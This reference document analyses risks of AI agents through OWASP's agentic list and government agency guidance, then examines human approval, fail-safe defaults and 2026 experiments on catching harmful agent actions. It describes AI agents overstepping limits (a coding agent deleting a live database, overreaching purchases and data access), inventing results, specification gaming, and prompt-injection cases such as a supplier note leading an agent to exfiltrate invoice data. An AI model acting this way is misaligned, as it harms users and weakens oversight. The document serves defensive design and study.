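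An agent can also use up money, computing time or other people's attention. Running out of resources can help errors spread and give attackers a way in, as in the agencies' scenario for structural risks. A small coordination flaw makes agents repeatedly plan the same work and hand each other unclear tasks. Tool calls increase until the system runs short of resources. Some parts then fail, the agents fill the gaps with invented results, and others accept these as true. Eventually, one agent selects a malicious tool that it might not have chosen under normal conditions.

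An agent can consume resources when nobody is using it. OpenClaw, the software that Shapira and colleagues used, starts a background check every 30 minutes by default. Most of these checks should end without action, but a mistaken instruction in the checklist would run again at the next check. Limits on the number of calls, the running time and the amount spent are the most direct control, and the software can stop the agent at the limit whatever caused the excess.

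### People trust the output too readily

Some harmful actions go ahead because a person approves them. In Sotiropoulos's example of human-agent trust exploitation (ASI09), an agent tells a finance employee that a supplier payment is safe and that it has verified the company's policy requirements. A false entry in the agent's memory influenced the verification. The employee approves the fraudulent payment.

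The employee had little chance of noticing, because the agent supplied both the proposal and the reasons for accepting it. The agencies note that developers typically train models to produce text like the text people rate highly, rather than to recognise questions they lack the information to answer. Even an agent with access to reliable sources may answer from what it learned in training, and its output often doesn't show which it used.

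OWASP's entry covers poorly designed systems as well as attackers, so it also applies to a summary that is overconfident but not meant to deceive. Hughes reports that OWASP's remedies include explicit confirmations, logs that nobody can alter, and safeguards in the user interface. Explicit confirmation is the weakest of these against the fraudulent payment, because the employee had already confirmed it. People may also become less attentive as they answer more prompts, which is known as approval fatigue.

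A better control is to give the approver information that doesn't come from the model. The application can take the account number from the pending payment, compare it with the supplier's number in the company's records and display any difference. For an email, it can show the actual recipient and text instead of the agent's description. The approver then judges the action itself and can still read the agent's explanation.

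### Nobody can reconstruct what happened

After something goes wrong, an organisation needs to know which instruction, agent or setting caused it. The agencies describe several agents that together approve payments or update records. One looks up information, another plans and another carries out the plan. If the result is wrong, it is hard to tell which part of the decision or which design choice was at fault, because each agent made only part of the decision and the logs are scattered. Running the task again may not help, because an agent can respond differently to the same prompt. Complete logs can also be so long and repetitive that investigators struggle to find the relevant lines.

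This is worse when an agent uses a person's account, because the log records everything the agent does under that person's name. TechRepublic calls this an attribution gap. In our example, you can't tell from a message in the Sent folder whether the user wrote it, approved it or never saw it. The user may have to answer for the message, while its cause goes unfixed and can produce another.

The most direct technical control is a record that links each tool call to the agent that made it, the request that led to it and the person, if any, who approved it. The record is only useful if the agent can't change it. The agencies recommend keeping agents in environments without write access to logs, and holding any request to delete logs until a person reviews it. In the procurement scenario, a log showing that the payment requests came from the compromised tool could have exposed the attacker much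 sooner.

But even with a complete record, people may disagree about who is responsible. The record can show that an agent followed a stranger's instruction using a credential that an administrator had issued, without establishing whether the administrator, the user or the developer should bear the loss. The agencies therefore advise organisations to define legal accountability and ownership of the risk in their policies before an incident occurs.

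### What each document covers thinly

The table maps OWASP's entries and the agencies' categories onto the six groups. Some fit more than one group, so they appear more than once.

| How harm arises | OWASP's agentic entries | Agencies' categories |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders steer the agent | ASI01 Agent Goal Hijack; ASI04 Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities; ASI06 Memory and Context Poisoning; ASI07 Insecure Inter-Agent Communication; ASI10 Rogue Agents (compromised agents) | Behaviour (malicious exploitation); structure (third-party components, communication); privilege (impersonation) |
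| The agent can reach too much | ASI02 Tool Misuse and Exploitation; ASI03 Identity and Privilege Abuse; ASI05 Unexpected Code Execution | Privilege; design and configuration |
| Harm without an attacker | ASI02 (ambiguous requests); ASI10 (misaligned agents) | Behaviour (misaligned goals, deception) |
| Errors spread or use up resources | ASI08 Cascading Failures; ASI02 (costly calls) | Structure |
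| People trust the output too readily | ASI09 Human-Agent Trust Exploitation | No category of its own; accountability (accuracy) in part |
| Nobody can reconstruct the cause | No entry of its own; ASI03 (attribution gaps) in part | Accountability; privilege (misleading logs) in part |

OWASP's list covers attackers better than ordinary errors. The definition Hughes quotes from it describes rogue agents as "malicious or compromised" agents that depart from their intended function. An agent that misunderstands its user is neither. Sotiropoulos describes rogue agents more broadly, as "misaligned or compromised", and illustrates the entry with the Replit case, in which a coding agent deleted a live database without any attacker. His wording fits that case better. A developer who works from the narrower definition could easily conclude that the entry does not cover ordinary errors.

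Accountability also has no entry in OWASP's list. Logging is among the remedies for other risks, so a developer who follows all of them would probably have decent records. But no entry explains why failing to assign responsibility is itself a harm, or advises an organisation to name someone who is accountable for the agent.

The agentic list also covers resource use only briefly, mainly as repeated calls to costly services under tool misuse. OWASP's LLM list fills this gap with its entry on unbounded consumption. According to DCOD's *OWASP Top 10 LLM 2026* (2026), excessive resource use is one of three final impacts in the list's 2026 edition, along with loss of confidential data and misinformation.

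The agencies cover accountability much more fully, with a separate category, a scenario and advice on both logs and responsibility. They are weaker on people's trust in agents. They recommend human approval for high-impact actions and suggest testing whether an agent can bypass it, but they have no category for cases where a convincing explanation misleads the approver. They even list greater user trust among the benefits of oversight. The missing category is a serious omission because the guidance relies so heavily on approval.

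Their treatment of harm without an attacker is better than OWASP's, but the scenario that introduces it is a poor illustration because it involves an attacker. A malicious insider asks an agent to install a security patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow this even when the person asking is outside the privileged IT group, which makes this another case of a confused deputy. The example of the agent that disables updates to avoid restarts would have introduced the category better.

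The agencies also say little about poisoned memory in their guidance. They warn that attackers can exploit memory and recommend monitoring it, but their explanation of data poisoning covers corrupted training data. OWASP's separate entry on memory poisoning is more useful to someone whose agent keeps notes from one day to the next.

### A test of coverage

A list is adequate if a reader can take any plausible failure of the email assistant, place it under an entry and find a control there. This test is also this reference's own synthesis. The control doesn't have to be detailed, but the entry should at least name the kind of control to look for. OWASP gives builders fuller guidance in separate documents such as *Securing Agentic Applications V2*, which covers access controls, protection while the agent runs, and testing.

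A stranger's email that makes the assistant forward confidential mail is easy to find in both lists. OWASP's list covers it under goal hijack and the agencies' guidance covers it under behaviour, and both recommend restricting the agent's privileges. A reply to the wrong Maria is also covered, but it is harder to find. The agencies mention misread intent directly and recommend approval where an error would be serious or hard to reverse. In OWASP's list, the reader has to look under tool misuse and exploitation, a title that suggests an attacker.

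If the user asks for an empty inbox and the assistant deletes every message, that is specification gaming. It falls under the agencies' behaviour category, and their advice on approval and reversibility would protect the mail. OWASP's entry on tool misuse covers the deletion of valuable data and recommends approval and narrower permissions. If the assistant instead exchanges automatic replies with another company's system all night, the agencies' structural category and their advice on rate limits apply. OWASP's agentic list only partly covers this case, but its LLM list has an entry that fits.

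The two documents differ most over the unexplained message in the Sent folder. The agencies provide a category and controls for it. OWASP's agentic list includes logging under other entries, but readers can find it only if they already know that logging is the answer, so the list fails the test here. OWASP's list does better with a draft that falsely claims Maria has agreed to a price, because its entry on trust fits the user who sends the draft unread. The agencies advise checking important outputs against several sources, which would catch the error, but they don't address the user's misplaced confidence.

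Neither the agentic list nor the agencies' guidance has an obvious entry for an agent that fails to act or to report something. Suppose the assistant sorts incoming mail and leaves an urgent message from Maria out of its daily summary. It has not sent or deleted anything, or exceeded its permissions. The agencies' remarks on accuracy come closest to covering this failure, and OWASP's LLM list might treat the summary as misinformation. Human approval would not help, because the assistant never proposes an action for the user to refuse. The user could find the omission only by checking some of the mail herself, or by having separate software flag messages from important senders regardless of what the assistant reports.

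## The case for human approval and for switching actions off by default

A language model will sometimes request a wrong action, through its own error or because someone has manipulated it. Even developers who have studied both risk lists cannot identify every such request in advance. They therefore have to limit the harm at the point where software carries out the action, by disabling some actions and having a person review others first.

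Hardly anyone disputes that models make bad requests. OWASP lists common causes: harmless but badly written prompts, a weak model, text from an attacker, and a compromised tool or other agent. Like the controls described earlier, a limit applied when the agent acts works whichever of these caused the request.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies give several reasons why even lengthy testing before release can't rule out bad requests from an agent. Besides the inconsistent and test-dependent behaviour already described, they note that small changes in wording can alter a test result and that test scenarios reproduce only some of the conditions of real use. An agent that passes its tests may therefore still make harmful requests, but these reasons don't show how often. The argument applies equally to an agent that makes one harmful request in a hundred and to one that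 makes one in a million, so it establishes only that a limit at the point of action has some value. How much of a burden that limit justifies depends on how often the agent fails.

The argument so far also doesn't require the checker to be a person. Wang and colleagues give a reason to involve one, which is that users leave out things only they know. A request such as "fix this bug" doesn't specify which files the user would hate to see changed, and a more capable model can't recover a preference the user never expressed. They cite experiments by Vijayvargiya and colleagues in which agents that could ask for clarification were up to 74% more successful at tasks than agents that could not. This is good evidence for asking users what they want before the work starts, but weaker evidence for approval prompts, because a user who knows what she wants may still not understand what a proposed command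 will do.

Wang and colleagues also examined 21 agent products and found that, as of April 2026, 15 asked people for approval during a run and 16 let people set boundaries on what the agent could reach. They regard this as large-scale confirmation that human participation works. However, companies may copy one another, and approval prompts are easy to build whether or not anyone reads them. Wang and colleagues also wrote that no deployed system trusted a model alone to decide whether an action is safe, but recent versions of Claude Code now start interactive sessions in auto mode, in which an automated reviewer makes most of the decisions the user used to make.

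### OWASP's three causes of excessive agency

OWASP traces excessive agency to too many functions, too many permissions or too much autonomy, and illustrates the differences with examples of agents that handle documents.

Excessive functionality means that the agent's tools do more than the task requires. For example, a developer who needs the agent to read documents in a repository might pick a third-party tool that can also modify and delete them. Or a team might replace a tool with a better one during development and forget to remove the original. The remedy is to give the agent only the tools and functions it needs.

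Permissions are excessive when the account a tool uses to connect to another system allows more than the tool needs, as when the email assistant connects through an administrator's account. A tool meant for reading a database may also use an account that can insert, change and delete records. The remedy is least privilege, which means giving each account only the permissions it needs and enforcing those limits in the database or document store itself, with each user signing in separately. An agent that recommends purchases might need only to read the table of products.

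An agent with suitable functions and permissions can still have excessive autonomy, for example if it deletes a user's documents without asking for confirmation. The remedy is to require human approval for high-impact actions. OWASP suggests placing the approval step in the tool that performs the action or in the system behind it. For example, an application that writes social media posts would ask for approval inside the function that publishes them, so every request to publish would need approval, whatever led the model to make it.

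Human approval depends on the attention and judgment of the person giving it, which limits on a tool's functions and permissions don't. It therefore makes sense to remove whatever the task doesn't need before asking anyone to approve the rest. In the document example, if the developer swaps the tool for one that can only read, nobody has to confirm deletions because the tool can't make them.

### Fail-safe defaults

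Switching actions off by default applies a principle much older than language models. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder listed "fail-safe defaults" among eight principles for designing secure systems, and credited E. Glaser with suggesting it in 1965. Under this principle, a system should deny access by default and specify when to grant it, rather than allow access by default and specify when to refuse it.

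Their main reason is that mistakes in a list of permitted actions are easier to notice than mistakes in a list of forbidden ones. Suppose a developer wants the email assistant to reply to messages but never forward them. If the developer lists the permitted actions and forgets to include saving drafts, the assistant can't save a draft, the user complains within days, and the developer fixes the list. If the developer instead lists the forbidden actions and forgets forwarding, the assistant can forward mail but everything appears to work, so the gap may go unnoticed until an attacker uses it or the model makes an error.

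Saltzer and Schroeder also described something close to human approval, which they called a "prescript": a rule that someone must follow before gaining access. They noted that it gives people an opportunity to judge whether the access is needed. Another of their principles is to use mechanisms that need two separately held keys, so that a single accident or deception can't open the lock. An approval prompt gives the second key to a person. But the keys are separate only if the person judges independently, so a user who approves a payment because the agent has assured her that it is correct adds very little protection.

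They were also wary of systems that reuse an earlier permission instead of checking again. The agencies describe a modern case in which an agent sorts customer support tickets and looks up account details. The organisation grants broad access when the system starts, without properly reviewing a scheduling component from another company. An attacker later compromises that component and reaches sensitive account functions because the agent still relies on the original permission. Checking each request could have blocked that access.

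Massacci explains in *Is ‘deny access’ a valid ‘fail-safe default’ principle for building security* that denying by default has a serious weakness, because refusal is safe only if doing nothing is safe. This usually holds for access to information, since a user whose request fails still has the information she had before. It may not hold when software controls physical things. Massacci describes a Finnish heating system that lost its network connection during an attack, restarted repeatedly to restore it, and eventually left the residents without heat. People had to disconnect the system by hand, and the outcome could have been worse if the software had refused them access.

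The designer of an agent therefore has to decide which state is safe for each action. An unsent reply to Maria can usually wait until the user returns. An agent that watches an overheating pump shouldn't wait, so the designer might authorise it to stop the pump at once but require approval to start it again. Massacci's examples also suggest that default refusal should restrict the agent but never the person trying to stop it.

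Anthropic's manual for Claude Code describes several defaults of this kind. Unattended runs start in Manual mode unless the developer chooses another, so the software denies unapproved calls. Commands in the sandbox have no network access by default. In auto mode, the agent must list the hosts a command needs, and approval opens them for that command only. Claude Code also denies an action if Anthropic's server is supposed to review it but returns no verdict. Claude's mail connection for organisations keeps a whole set of tools off until an account owner enables it.

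These defaults can change between versions. Until version 2.1.302 of Claude Code, some non-interactive runs could start in auto mode, so the product became stricter for those runs. The default for interactive sessions became less strict, changing from Manual mode to auto mode. An organisation that relies on a default should therefore set it explicitly.

### Off, ask each time, ask once or allow

The two safeguards differ in when a person decides whether to allow an action. If an action is off by default, someone decides before the agent starts work, often an administrator with time to think about it. The agent then can't take the action even if the user would approve it at that moment. If the user must approve the action each time, she decides when the details are known. She can see that a message is going to the wrong person, which nobody could have known when choosing the settings, but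 she has to pay attention each time.

A middle option is for the agent to propose a series of steps, which the user approves or rejects together. In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent reads files, explores and writes a plan, and the software normally blocks edits to the user's source files until the user approves it. The user then chooses whether to approve each edit individually or let auto mode handle the edits. This choice matters because a step that sounds reasonable in a plan, such as "tidy the test folder", can still lead the agent to delete a file the user needs. Plan approval catches a wrong approach before much work is wasted, but it can't catch an error that arises while the agent carries out the plan.

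An action set to "allow" runs without anyone approving it at the time. This suits actions that are harmless or easy to reverse, such as finding a free slot in the user's own calendar. Users can also choose this setting just to avoid prompts.

A system will normally need several of these settings. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) describes an "approval gate" that checks each action against deny rules, then against allow rules, and sends whatever remains to a person. The order matters when rules overlap. For example, if one rule allows replies to colleagues and another denies attachments from the payroll folder, the software blocks a reply to a colleague with a payroll file attached because the deny rules come first. An action that the designer didn't foresee matches neither rule and goes to a person, so the gate also has a fail-safe default.

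Huang and Zhou sort actions by how reversible they are and how much damage they would do. They warn that overly broad categories block safe actions, while very fine ones are a burden to maintain. For harm that gets past the approval step, they recommend nested limits, starting with a sandbox around the running program, followed by restrictions on file and network access, and then caps on the rate of calls and on spending. If our assistant could spend at most £50 a day on bookings, a mistaken approval could cost no more than £50 in a day.

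### An illustrative calculation

A simple formula shows how approval and disabled tools reduce harm in different ways:

Expected daily loss = calls × share harmful × (1 − catch rate) × loss per harmful action

The catch rate is the share of harmful actions that the reviewer stops. As an invented example, suppose an agent makes 200 tool calls a day, a person reviews every one, and 1 call in 1,000 is harmful. The agent then proposes 200 × 0.001 = 0.2 harmful actions a day, or one every five days.

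| Catch rate | Harmful actions carried out per day | Roughly one every | Per day after disabling a tool that carries half the harmful calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.02 | 50 days | 0.01 |
| 15% | 0.17 | 6 days | 0.085 |

If each harmful action costs £1,000, the expected loss is £20 a day with the careful reviewer and £170 with the inattentive one. Disabling the tool halves both losses, because the harmful calls made through it never reach the reviewer. To halve the loss through closer attention alone, the careful reviewer would have to catch 95% of harmful calls instead of 90%, and the inattentive one 57.5% instead of 15%.

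Disabling the tool also stops its legitimate uses. If it accounts for 40 of the 200 calls, the user gives up about 40 useful actions a day to prevent 0.1 harmful proposals. With the inattentive reviewer, this is worthwhile if a harmful action does more than about 470 times as much harm as a useful one does good. With the careful reviewer, the threshold is about 4,000 times. The case for switching a tool off is therefore strongest when the tool is rarely useful, its errors do serious harm and nobody reliable is available to review its calls.

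If each prompt takes ten seconds, reviewing 200 prompts takes about 33 minutes a day, which costs roughly £17 at £30 an hour. The careful reviewer prevents 0.18 harmful actions a day, so the time pays for itself once a harmful action costs more than about £93. For the inattentive reviewer, who prevents 0.03 a day, the break-even cost is about £560. Asking for approval of every call is a poor use of time if most mistakes are cheap to fix.

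The software could instead ask for approval of only the riskiest calls. Suppose 20 of the 200 calls account for 80% of the harmful actions. The other 180 then run without review and produce 0.04 harmful actions a day. If the reviewer still catches only 15% of the harmful actions among the 20, a total of 0.176 a day get through, slightly more than before, though the user saves 30 minutes. If fewer prompts raise the catch rate to 90%, the total falls to 0.056, about a third of the original figure. So selective prompting mainly saves time, and it reduces harm only if people use some of that time to review the remaining prompts more carefully.

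The formula treats the catch rate as fixed, but it may fall as the number of prompts rises, and only experiments can supply real values. The formula also counts each call separately, so it leaves out harm that calls cause only in combination. A single average loss can mislead too, so a wrong calendar entry and a deleted customer database belong in separate calculations, each with its own likelihood and loss.

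### Limits that software enforces

An approval requirement does nothing if the agent can act without approval. Many products let users write standing instructions in a text file, such as "ask me before deleting anything". The model reads the file with everything else in its context and usually follows it. But it may instead follow an injected instruction that contradicts the file. Wang and colleagues found that 5 of the 14 sets of policy controls in the products they surveyed depended on the model following such standing instructions.

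Enforced limits, such as deny rules and narrow credentials, don't depend on the model's compliance. But deny rules, unlike narrow credentials, have to recognise an action to block it. Anthropic warns that with one optional feature switched on, commands can take forms that the rules don't match.

Ordinary users most need firm limits but are the least able to write them. Wang and colleagues found that these users tend to write in plain language, which leaves enforcement to the model, while developers and administrators write configuration files and code that software can enforce. Automatically translating plain language into enforceable rules does not yet fully solve this problem. Wang and colleagues report that the translator in AgentSpec, a research system, found only about 71% of the necessary constraints. Makers could help by offering ordinary users a few firm switches, such as "never send"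 or "never delete permanently".

### What the person sees and can do

Wang and colleagues describe approval along six dimensions. The last column applies them to the email assistant as an illustration.

| Dimension | Choices in the survey | Possible choice for the email assistant |
|---|---|---|
| What the person approves | A single call, a batch, a plan, a file change or wider access | The outgoing message |
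| How finely approval is divided | By command, tool, plan or session, or according to risk | Each message separately |
| What triggers the prompt | Every action, leaving a sandbox, estimated risk, a listed pattern, a user's rule or the agent's low confidence | Any recipient outside the company |
| Possible answers | Allow or refuse, remember the answer, edit, or add comments | Send, edit or refuse |
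| Ways to reduce fatigue | Remembered answers, sandboxes, risk screening, plan approval or permission for a whole session | No prompts for drafts |
| Information shown | A bare question, the raw command, an explanation of the risk, a before-and-after comparison or a plan | The actual recipient, text and attachments |

The information shown in an approval prompt probably deserves the most attention, because the other choices only determine when a person looks and what she can answer. Wang and colleagues found that prompts for file changes and plans show the most information, while the much more common prompts for single commands often show one line of raw text, which programmers may be able to judge but most other people can't. A user would learn far more from "Delete 4,312 messages, including 96 unread, with no way to restore them" than from the name of the deletion function. The software,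 not the model, should compute these numbers.

The choices an approval prompt offers also matter. If an agent drafts a reply that is right except for the date, a user who can only allow or refuse it must either reject it and explain the problem or let the wrong date through. With an edit button, users are much less tempted to approve something that is nearly right.

### Time, competence and cost

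The reviewer also needs enough time and knowledge to judge the action. The agencies warn that agents can work faster than people can monitor them. An approval prompt solves part of this problem by making the agent wait, but a user who returns to 60 pending requests has a reason to rush through them.

Whether an approver knows enough to judge a request depends on who is asked. The user of our assistant knows which Maria she meant, but she may not know whether a change to the company's mail server is safe, so that request should go to an administrator. The agencies suggest that several agents approve actions with moderate stakes, and that both the agents and a human approve actions with high stakes. They also advise organisations to train staff in how AI works, which helps with general judgement but can't replace familiarity with the accounts or systems involved.

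Delay is often a bigger problem than reading time. A prompt that takes ten seconds to answer may hold up a task for two hours if it appears while the user is in a two-hour meeting. Critics conclude that human approval cannot scale. Wang and colleagues reply that browser makers faced a similar problem when people ignored warnings about insecure connections. Designers simplified the wording, showed fewer warnings and made safe choices automatic, and according to Wang and colleagues, both compliance and security improved greatly. The comparison is encouraging but limited, because a browser warning concerns one kind of danger, while an agent's prompts can concern any action its tools allow.

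A more direct answer is to reduce the number of decisions that need a person. Wang and colleagues cite a report by Anthropic that letting Claude Code run commands in a sandbox without individual approval cut its approval prompts by 84%. The sandbox limits the damage an unapproved command can do, so nobody has to trust the model more. The agent can also prepare several drafts while the user is away and present them together. Some delay will remain, which the agencies accept for irreversible actions. They advise organisations to prioritise resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency.

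### Who decides what needs approval

The agencies recommend that a system's designers or operators decide when it needs human approval, and never leave that decision to the agent. If the agent classified its own actions, the error that led it to take a harmful action could also lead it to label the action harmless. For example, an agent that misread a request to "clear out the project" might carry out a mass deletion and judge it routine.

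They advise organisations to classify each kind of action by its potential impact, its likelihood and how easily someone could reverse it. Their examples of actions that should have a checkpoint are system resets, sending data out of the network and deleting critical records. They also want designers to prevent agents approved for low-risk work from moving on to riskier work by themselves, and to prevent all agents from changing their own privileges.

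Another of their recommendations, that the agent should stop and refer uncertain situations to a person, seems to conflict with this because it relies on the agent to recognise its own uncertainty. The two are compatible if the agent can add approval prompts but never remove them. An assistant that is unsure which Maria the user means should ask, even if the operator's rules would let it send the message without approval. But if the rules require approval, the agent shouldn't skip it, however confident it is.

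Besides approval, the agencies recommend other forms of human control: live monitoring, the ability to interrupt a task while it runs, and auditing and reversal afterwards. They advise organisations to prioritise refusals for review. A refusal may reveal a faulty setting or an attack, and the reviewer who stopped one harmful message may not see the next one.

Approval can also shift blame from the people who built the system to the person who clicked. A company could show its users hundreds of uninformative prompts a day and point to the log when something goes wrong. The agencies recommend assigning responsibility for errors clearly, but they don't say how to divide it between designer and approver. A reasonable rule would hold approvers responsible for what the prompt showed them, if they had time to consider it. The designer or operator would remain responsible for a missing warning, an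 impossible workload or access the agent never needed. Companies would then have a reason to improve their prompts, since they would be responsible for poor ones.

### Giving the agent more freedom gradually

The agencies recommend that an organisation start with limited access and clearly defined low-risk tasks, then extend the agent's autonomy step by step while people continue to oversee it. The organisation should evaluate the agent continuously to guide each step, and withdraw autonomy or access after failures. The email assistant might start by summarising messages, then write drafts, then send replies with approval, and finally send routine replies to colleagues unprompted.

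An organisation needs a fair amount of evidence before each step. With the calculation's invented figures of 200 calls a day and a harmful request in 1 of every 1,000, there is about a 37% chance that five days will pass without a harmful request, so a clean first week proves little. The chance of a clean record falls to about 5% after about 3,000 calls, or 15 days, and a clean record at that point would suggest that the true rate is lower. Even then, the record counts only the harmful requests that somebody noticed, so an inattentive reviewer can make an agent look ready for more freedom when it isn't.

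## Experiments on whether people catch harmful actions

The calculation above used invented catch rates, but several experiments published in 2026 measured how often people stop harmful actions. With ordinary approval prompts, the results range from about 14% to 60%. All the experiments used simulated or assigned tasks, so they don't show how often a particular user would catch harmful actions involving her own files and accounts.

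### One dangerous command among routine prompts

The largest experiment, reported in Anthropic's product announcement *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), compared people with the automated reviewer in Claude Code. A research vendor hired 1,053 testers for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study, not on their own projects, and answered approval prompts as the agent worked. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text on the screen changed, so approving it did no damage. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them, but not for which behaviour.

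Testers refused the dangerous command in 143 of 1,053 cases, or 13.6%. The automated reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that the reviewer blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, and that testers blocked 6 that the reviewer allowed. It follows that both blocked 137 commands (937 − 800) and neither blocked 110 (1,053 − 937 − 6).

| | Reviewer blocked | Reviewer allowed | Total |
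|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If a refusal by either a tester or the reviewer had been enough to stop a command, together they would have blocked 943, or 89.6%. That is only 0.6 percentage points more than the reviewer blocked alone.

The testers were also worse at catching the commands that the automated reviewer missed. They refused 5% of the commands it allowed (6 of 116), but 15% of those it blocked (137 of 937). Some commands probably looked harmless to both. A person who checks after an automated reviewer may therefore add less protection than their overall catch rate suggests. However, the testers worked without an automated reviewer. Someone who sees only a few doubtful commands a day might read them more carefully, or might relax because software has already checked them.

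Testers also blocked a smaller share of dangerous commands later in a session, about 5% after 50 or more prompts compared with about 17% early on, while the reviewer's rate stayed flat. This fits approval fatigue, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. Testers who click quickly get through more prompts, so the late group may have included more people who were careless from the start. Even if fatigue explains the whole decline, it isn't the main problem, because testers already approved about 83% of dangerous commands early in a session.

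Anthropic had an interest in the result, because it built the reviewer and published the study to justify making it the default. The announcement doesn't list the dangerous commands or give the number of different ones, so outsiders can't judge how obvious the danger was. The comparison also leaves out harmless commands, so a reviewer that blocked everything would score 100%. A separate test is needed to measure the reviewer's false alarms.

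The artificial setting may have made the testers less careful, because they had no files of their own to lose, or more careful, because they knew someone was evaluating them. With this many people, random variation accounts for only about two points either way, so the setting is a much bigger source of doubt. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves. That advice makes sense if people read such requests much more carefully than the testers read theirs.

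### Rules written in advance

Users could avoid many approval prompts by deciding beforehand what an agent may do. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested whether such rules also stop more overreach. In the study, 113 people in the United States who did not work in software each supervised an assistant through the same simulated day of 18 actions, which included sorting mail, travelling to an airport and finishing the plans for a trip.

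The day's stated goals required 11 of these actions, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The assistant also proposed seven that were overreach: phoning the airport, buying $12 of travel insurance, buying a $25 lounge pass, permanently deleting an old timesheet, reading bank transactions, reading private messages and posting publicly that the user was travelling.

One group approved or refused every action. In another, an automated reviewer let some actions run and sent the rest to the participant. The third group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and accessing private information. Actions outside these categories ran automatically.

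| | Approval of every action | Automated reviewer, then the person | Rules written in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Approval prompts per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Time spent on decisions and rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

After adjustment, the rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than approval of every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1 points). They also blocked 14.5 points less than an automated reviewer arrangement, but that difference was not statistically significant after Yan corrected for the number of tests. People had fewer prompts to answer under the rules, but the reduction in total time was too small to be sure of.

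The rules achieved little because most left the decision until the action came up. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. Of the 245 overreach actions in this group (seven for each of 35 people), "never" rules blocked 31 and "allow" rules let 15 run. The "ask" rules referred the other 199 to the participants, who approved 133, so 148 overreach actions ran in total.

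But "ask" rules alone should only have made this group resemble the per-action group, which was asked about every action. It did worse because its members approved 67% of the overreach they saw, compared with 40% in the per-action group. Some increase was expected because people who wrote "never" rules weren't prompted about those actions, which left more permissive participants to answer. This can't explain the whole gap, because even when blocked actions are counted, 60% of overreach actions ran in the rules group, compared with 40% in the per-action group.

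People who have written a rule may feel they have already been careful, but Yan didn't test this and says the design can't identify the cause. Participants reported feeling a high degree of control under all three arrangements, so they apparently didn't notice that the rules protected them less.

The broad categories explain part of the preference for "ask". Never letting the assistant spend money would have blocked the lounge pass, but also the ride to the airport. In the private-information category, however, both actions were overreach, so "never" would not have blocked anything the user needed, and 23 of 35 people still chose "ask". They could not have known in advance that both actions would be overreach. Participants in this group also approved 24 of the 56 prompts for kinds of action to which they had answered "never" before the simulated day began.

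The group with the automated reviewer had a similar problem. The reviewer sent all seven overreach actions to the participants, who approved 46% of them. If it had blocked everything it was unsure about, no overreach would have run, but it would also have stopped three required actions: the airport ride, the deletion of a promotional email and the deletion of a duplicate itinerary. Participants in this group saw 10 prompts instead of 18, but they did not refuse a larger share of the overreach.

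The study has weaknesses beyond its short, simulated day. Yan first assigned people to the groups at random but later added participants only to the rules group. The late recruits did not produce the result, because among the 94 people from the original random assignment, the rules still blocked 25 points less overreach than per-action approval. But the groups also differed in when people made decisions and how much each decision covered, so the experiment compares three complete arrangements and can't show that writing rules is itself harmful.

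### Permitted actions that add up to a forbidden result

Even a careful person can approve a harmful action if the harm doesn't show in the action itself. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to check supplier invoices and send the external auditor only summary totals. A prompt injection in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the full invoice rows into a file. A few steps later, the agent asks to send that file to the auditor. The user has allowed the agent to send files, the auditor is an approved recipient and the file has an ordinary name, so the approval prompt gives no reason to refuse. Sending the file breaks the user's restriction only because the agent put the full invoice rows in it earlier.

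Approving each step separately can't reliably prevent this, because the person needs to know how the steps are connected. A complete log contains that information, but the reader has to find the two or three entries that matter. Hossain and colleagues therefore designed an approval screen called the Cumulative Consent Ledger. It shows the user's original restriction word for word at the top, then the file's history beside the exact action, file and recipient. Just above the buttons, it shows a description of the combined effect, in this case that "the attachment was built from raw invoice rows" and would go to the auditor. The person can check the description by opening the log entries behind it. They still have to compare the effect with the restriction, because the screen doesn't label the action a violation.

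To produce that statement, the system has to track where each file came from. A monitor records the agent's tool calls, their inputs and their effects, without relying on the agent's description of them. Whenever the agent creates a file, the monitor assigns it the origins of everything used to make it. If one input came from source A and another from sources B and C, the new file's recorded origins include A, B and C. A copy of that file inherits all three, so renaming or copying data doesn't hide its source.

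This method is cautious, since the agent may not have used every input. It also isn't enough to decide the invoice case, because a file of totals comes from the raw rows too. The monitor has to record whether the agent copied the rows or derived something from them, and compare that with what the user allowed. If its record is incomplete, it returns "unknown" instead of treating the action as safe.

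In the experiment, 80 unpaid volunteers from social media acted as reviewers, 20 for each of four screens. Each made 12 decisions, half of them on harmful requests. Each screen in the following table gave reviewers more information than the one above it, except the last. That screen, the ledger, contained the same facts as the log but arranged them around the combined effect.

| Approval screen | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
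|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Details, the user's restriction and a log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| Ledger | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

The benefit of the ledger over the log is uncertain. Reviewers approved 29 of 120 harmful requests with the ledger and 39 of 120 with the log. The adjusted estimate was 7.9 percentage points fewer approvals with the ledger, but the 95% credible interval runs from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more. Hossain and colleagues did not preregister their analysis and call it exploratory. Most of the fall in unsafe approvals came from showing people the details, the restriction and the history, in either format.

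The ledger also did not help with some of the cases it was designed for. When the violation depended on a link across several steps, reviewers approved 7 of 30 harmful requests with each screen. A one-sentence statement may be too short when data has passed through several files.

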